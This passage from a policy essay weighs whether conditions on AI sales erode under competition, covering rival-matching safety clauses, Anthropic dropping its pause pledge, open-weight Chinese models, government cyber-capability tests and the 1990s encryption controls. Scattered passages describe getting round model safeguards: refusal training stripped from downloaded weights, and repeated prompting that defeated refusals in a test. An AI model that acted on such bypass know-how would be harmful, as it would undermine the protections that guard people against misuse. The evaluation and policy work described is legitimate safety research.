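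OpenAI set conditions on doing this. It would first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The same reasoning underlies the supplier's inequality, where r is high once a rival's dangerous system is available, so one company's strictness prevents less harm.

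The weakness of the clause is that it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 and a rival releases a similar system whose safeguards rate 4. OpenAI could then drop to 5, and so could any other company with the same clause. They would not push one another below 5, since each must stay above the laxest developer, but one company's decision would still halve the strength of their safeguards. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether it had met its own conditions. Under the export credit agreement, a government matches a rival's loan only for a single deal, whereas OpenAI's lower requirements could apply to every user of a model.

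In February 2026, the month it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise to pause had been in its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone.

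Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told the magazine he worried that danger could now rise gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. A simpler objection is that a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close behind, because a company is then most tempted to carry on, yet that is also when Anthropic's argument for dropping the promise is strongest. Anthropic would reply that a pause by one company achieves little if the others overtake it within months.

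Anthropic stood firm on one commitment and dropped another in the same month, probably because keeping the second would have hurt its business more. Sales to the Pentagon were a tiny part of its total, though the threatened penalty was large, whereas a long pause could have made every product it sells obsolete.

Abiri distrusts such appeals to rivalry and cites OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the US government, which warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". But a company that loosens its promises because of competitors may also have an honest reason to want a law that binds both the company and its competitors.

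### Common standards and legal minimums

The closest the companies have to a common standard is a scale for rating bypasses, which Anthropic is drafting with its partners. Anthropic says it would start deploying countermeasures against the worst kind, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it had confirmed the severity. It has invited outside researchers to report possible bypasses of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

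The scale is not yet a minimum standard, because the published draft sets no score at which every company must fix or withdraw a model. It would not cover the Pentagon's case, since a customer that uses a model for surveillance with the supplier's permission is not bypassing any restrictions. Anthropic has also proposed a voluntary security and evaluation standard for leading developers to share. American antitrust law limits how much further companies can go together, because it can treat an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott.

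Governments can set a minimum without that problem. Anthropic wants binding rules that apply equally to all developers of the most advanced models. Froman notes that the United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, which leaves officials to improvise with export controls and supply-chain designations.

Some proposals directly address military use. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" that would give a human operator at least a few seconds to consider what an AI weapon is about to do. It argues that an operator with less time would only rubber-stamp the action. It also wants Congress to verify AI systems thoroughly before the Pentagon awards a contract. The Future of Life Institute, another advocacy group, is asking for better testing and more openness about companies' dealings with the military. In April, Axios reported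 that outside groups hoped to add safeguards to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating in early December.

A law of this kind would almost completely remove the competitive penalty for sales to the Pentagon. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all agreed to lawful uses, so any use that Congress made unlawful would fall outside all three contracts. The Pentagon could not escape the rule by changing supplier, and no company would have to refuse an order and risk being designated a threat. The rule would still depend on the government obeying it and on someone being able to check classified work.

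Use restrictions are harder to maintain on exports. If American law required every American developer to ban mass surveillance by foreign customers, Anthropic would no longer lose those customers to xAI because of its own ban. It could still lose them to a Chinese developer, which the law would not bind. How much business it lost would depend on how good the Chinese models were, and a government that wants to watch its own citizens may not need the best model.

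## Downloadable models and conditions that cannot be enforced

A rival seller can still cancel a sale or cut off access. France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant and then cancelled the sale, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from every customer within hours. Moonshot gave up that power over Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, when it put the model's weights online. People who have copied the files can keep using them whatever Moonshot or the Chinese or US government later decides. Pressure on Moonshot could still change the terms of its next model.

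Safeguards built in before release are weak too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo this training easily. If someone finds a flaw in the safeguards, the developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it.

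Honest buyers have good reasons to want the same freedom. With a downloaded model, their data stays on their own machines and no supplier can alter or retire the model, which has mattered more to foreign buyers since the suspension of June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as one of several hedges against losing access, but warn that they are more politically exposed than people assume.

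### What the licences ask

An open-weight release still comes with a licence. These three show how much the terms vary:

| Licence | Commercial terms | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | Very large products must display the model's name | None |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | The same, and large businesses that sell access to models need a separate agreement | Obey applicable law |
| Meta's Llama 4 (April 2025) | Products must display the name "Llama", and companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate licence | A long list of banned uses, including military ones |

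Moonshot AI's commercial terms became stricter between K2 and K3, but its safety terms hardly changed. The K3 licence requires a separate agreement once a company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. Interconnected, a technology blog, calls this threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. Buyers who run K3 only for internal purposes are exempt from the commercial terms. A police force could therefore use it to search private messages without asking Moonshot, as long as this was legal under the laws its own government writes.

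Some companies that host Kimi models add their own terms. Databricks, an American data company, forbids customers from using the models to build competing AI systems, which is another commercial condition.

Moonshot has a fair chance of enforcing its commercial terms because companies that sell access to K3 have to advertise. Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that seven providers were already offering the model through OpenRouter on the day the weights came out. Moonshot could find them and take them to court.

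People who break a ban on military use or hacking have good reason to hide it. Even if the developer finds them, it can do little. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from a military academy, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for military intelligence work. Meta said this broke its rules, but it had no way to take the model back.

### How good a substitute is Kimi K3?

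Government testers at UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed K3 a week after its launch, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their first test, ExploitBench, measures how well a model can turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model. Leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which attackers can run any code they like on the target. The leading models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

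The second test simulates an attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the leading American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so in six and seven. Nobody defended the simulated network and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result applies mainly to small, badly protected organisations.

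K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what a criminal could get from each product. A criminal who opens an ordinary account with an American developer has to get past classifiers like those on Fable 5, so K3 might be more useful to that person even though it scored less than half as high. Neither hacking ability nor a lack of refusals matters much to a company that wants help with its bookkeeping.

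Other open-weight models refuse just as little. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks that AISI set it, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Repeated attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that one long run at the simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

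### A safeguard that Moonshot chose

Moonshot took more care with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily with longer training. It removed security-related material from two stages of training but kept the general coding tasks. On Moonshot's own test of attacks on real software, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of tasks, and the released version solved 81 per cent.

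*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model is still far more dangerous than K3, which solved 33.3 per cent. Someone with enough skill and computing power could also train the released model on the missing material.

But the decision does not fit the erosion argument well. No buyer or supplier agreement is known to have required it, and Moonshot reported a higher score, 85.7 per cent, for DeepSeek's rival open model. Moonshot could be more careful than DeepSeek without losing many customers, because most want a model that programs well and have no use for its hacking skills. It may also have had regulators in mind, since China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools the week before.

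Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It justified releasing K3.1 Pro by pointing out that the model was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under this rule, the level of capability that Moonshot considers acceptable rises as closed models improve.

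### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by how long ago the best closed model had the same score. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the lag in general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds a similar lag in the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Barry, finds a longer lag in hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) has the most recent figures for general ability.

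| Source | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General, K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |
| AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for hacking through most of 2025, so its figures suggest the gap narrowed. Barry's later estimate, made with a different method, suggests it may have stopped narrowing. Raschka's figures for general ability show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025 and K3 was 95 days behind. VnExpress' *Mô hình AI mở của Trung Quốc có thể kém hơn* (November 2026) reported new tests suggesting that Chinese open models may be weaker than earlier estimates implied.

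The best closed models can now also break into harder targets. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security and no route that the designers had deliberately left open. The two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, again with their safeguards off, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If open models stay six or seven months behind in hacking, one that can do this will be available to download by about the middle of 2027. But AISI warned in its earlier study that past lags do not show whether open models will match the latest jumps.

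### What a delay is worth

A safeguard on the leading model can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but only until someone else publishes a model with the same ability. The value of the delay depends on how people use the time.

Suppose a new hosted model can find serious flaws in software, and its supplier blocks attackers from using it that way. An open-weight model with the same ability appears six months later. Without the block, attackers would do 10 units of harm in the first month. Defenders use the hosted model to repair software, which reduces the monthly harm by 1 unit each month until none is left after ten months. The total would be 55 units. The block prevents the harm of the first six months, which is 45 units, and leaves 10. If the open-weight model appeared after three months instead, the block would prevent 27 units and leave 28.

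If the defenders repaired nothing, attackers would keep doing 10 units of harm every month. Over two years, the six-month delay would prevent only 60 of the 240 units.

The block can also get in the defenders' way, as some security professionals complained that the classifiers on Fable 5 did. If it halves their speed, the monthly harm falls by only 0.5 each month. The harm left after the six-month delay is then 52.5, only slightly less than the 55 with no block. This is a strong argument for giving trusted defenders fuller access, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

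The arrival of the open-weight model also changes the supplier's decision. With the earlier margin of 10 and harm of 30, the supplier keeps the condition until it expects the substitute to do more than 20 units of harm. It should then drop the condition on the old model, though by then it may have a newer model on which the same condition is still worth keeping.

A delay does nothing about uses, such as sorting through intercepted messages, for which existing open-weight models are already good enough.

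### Why buyers still pay for hosted models

Running K3 is expensive even if its weights are free. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, and an Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a buyer would need 20 H100s, costing about $500,000, just to hold the model. Serving many users at once would take more. The expense is a real obstacle for a small company, but much less of one for a government.

Most buyers would rather pay someone else to run the model. Moonshot's own service charged $3 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $15 per million output tokens for K3, about half as much as OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, points out that the saving was smaller than these prices suggest, because K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model. Running a standard set of tests on K3 cost 29 per cent less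 than on GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 per cent less than on Fable 5. K3 also generated answers at less than half the speed of either.

Moonshot also had a supply problem, and stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. This would have worried buyers who need a dependable service. Taboga adds that large American companies bundle AI with products their customers already use, and that these customers trust the companies' contracts and find switching troublesome.

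Investors seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in Zhipu AI, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, fell by 35 per cent, and shares in MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell by 17 per cent. Contracts linked to the future share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by only 5 and 2 per cent. Other news was also moving markets then, so Taboga does not claim that K3 caused these falls. But they fit the view that K3 was a closer substitute for other Chinese models than for Fable 5.

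Open-weight models are nonetheless heavily used. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that in August 2026 one American hosting company, Fireworks, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's service for developers had handled in late March. A host like this could set conditions for its customers, but not very burdensome ones, because customers could move to another host or run the model themselves.

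Adoption differs greatly by region. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had 89 per cent of the market in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia, and that people in Africa used it two to four times as much as people in other regions. These estimates are only a rough guide to who downloads models, because they are almost a year old, cover only one Chinese developer and include use of its free chatbot.

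American AI companies do not offer their services in Russia, Belarus or Cuba, so buyers there had no chance to reject American conditions. Africa is a better place to test the erosion argument, but price is an obvious rival explanation for people's choices there. A free chatbot appeals to people who cannot afford a subscription, whatever they think of American conditions.

### Limits on the Chinese supply

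Most of the best open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, which may not be able or allowed to keep publishing them. These companies need chips, and Constantin notes that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia ones. The November rule should also make it harder for such companies to rent computing power abroad, which could lengthen the lag.

It may not lengthen it by much. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that American controls limit the computing power of Chinese developers, but points out that DeepSeek produced a highly competitive model by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. A shortage of chips may even encourage open releases. A company that cannot serve all its customers can publish the weights and let other companies run the model on their own computers, which Krywko suggests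 is part of the appeal for Moonshot. American chip controls might therefore help to produce exports on which no one can enforce conditions.

The Chinese government could also restrict the supply. Its draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of technology for generating malware with AI and restrict AI tools that look for software flaws, according to AsiaOne. AsiaOne reported when the draft appeared that it exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Beijing therefore seems to want open releases to continue. If a new model counts as public as soon as it is released, a developer could escape the controls by publishing it. Otherwise, officials could stop a dangerous model before anyone downloads it.

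If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, buyers would keep the models they have, but those models would soon become outdated. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed model on 3 December, so without a successor it would be about 15 months behind a year later. Buyers could switch to other open-weight models long before then. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 177 days behind, so losing the Chinese supply would roughly double the lag, from three months to six. The American government has more influence over Amazon than over Moonshot. According to Mozilla, the government debated banning open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

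### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried before to control the export of something anyone can copy. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition. Mass-market products were fairly easy to export only if they used short keys, usually 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and a computer can try them all. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, offered Americans a version with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners the 40-bit one. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the 40-bit version in eight days, using about 120 computers.

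Foreigners did not have to accept the weak version. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad. The US government investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors who faced no such limits. In January 2000 the government let them export retail products with keys of any length to most countries.

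The controls had an effect while they lasted, although this case seems to strongly support the erosion argument. Most people use whatever encryption comes with their software, so weak keys remained common abroad even though strong ones were free. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015, researchers discovered that attackers could make many websites and browsers fall back on the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed.

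The comparison with AI is imperfect. Encryption mainly protects its users, so the American condition made buyers less safe. Safeguards against hacking or biological weapons do not have that effect. PGP also ran on an ordinary home computer, whereas K3 needs a roomful of expensive equipment to serve many people.

The most important difference is that AI models become outdated faster than ciphers. A good cipher from 1992 still protected messages ten years later, so foreigners who had one didn't need anything more from American suppliers. K3.1 Pro fell another 29 days behind the leading models in the first 29 days after its weights were released. Buyers who want the newest abilities have to return to the leading developers every few months, and those developers can set conditions each time.
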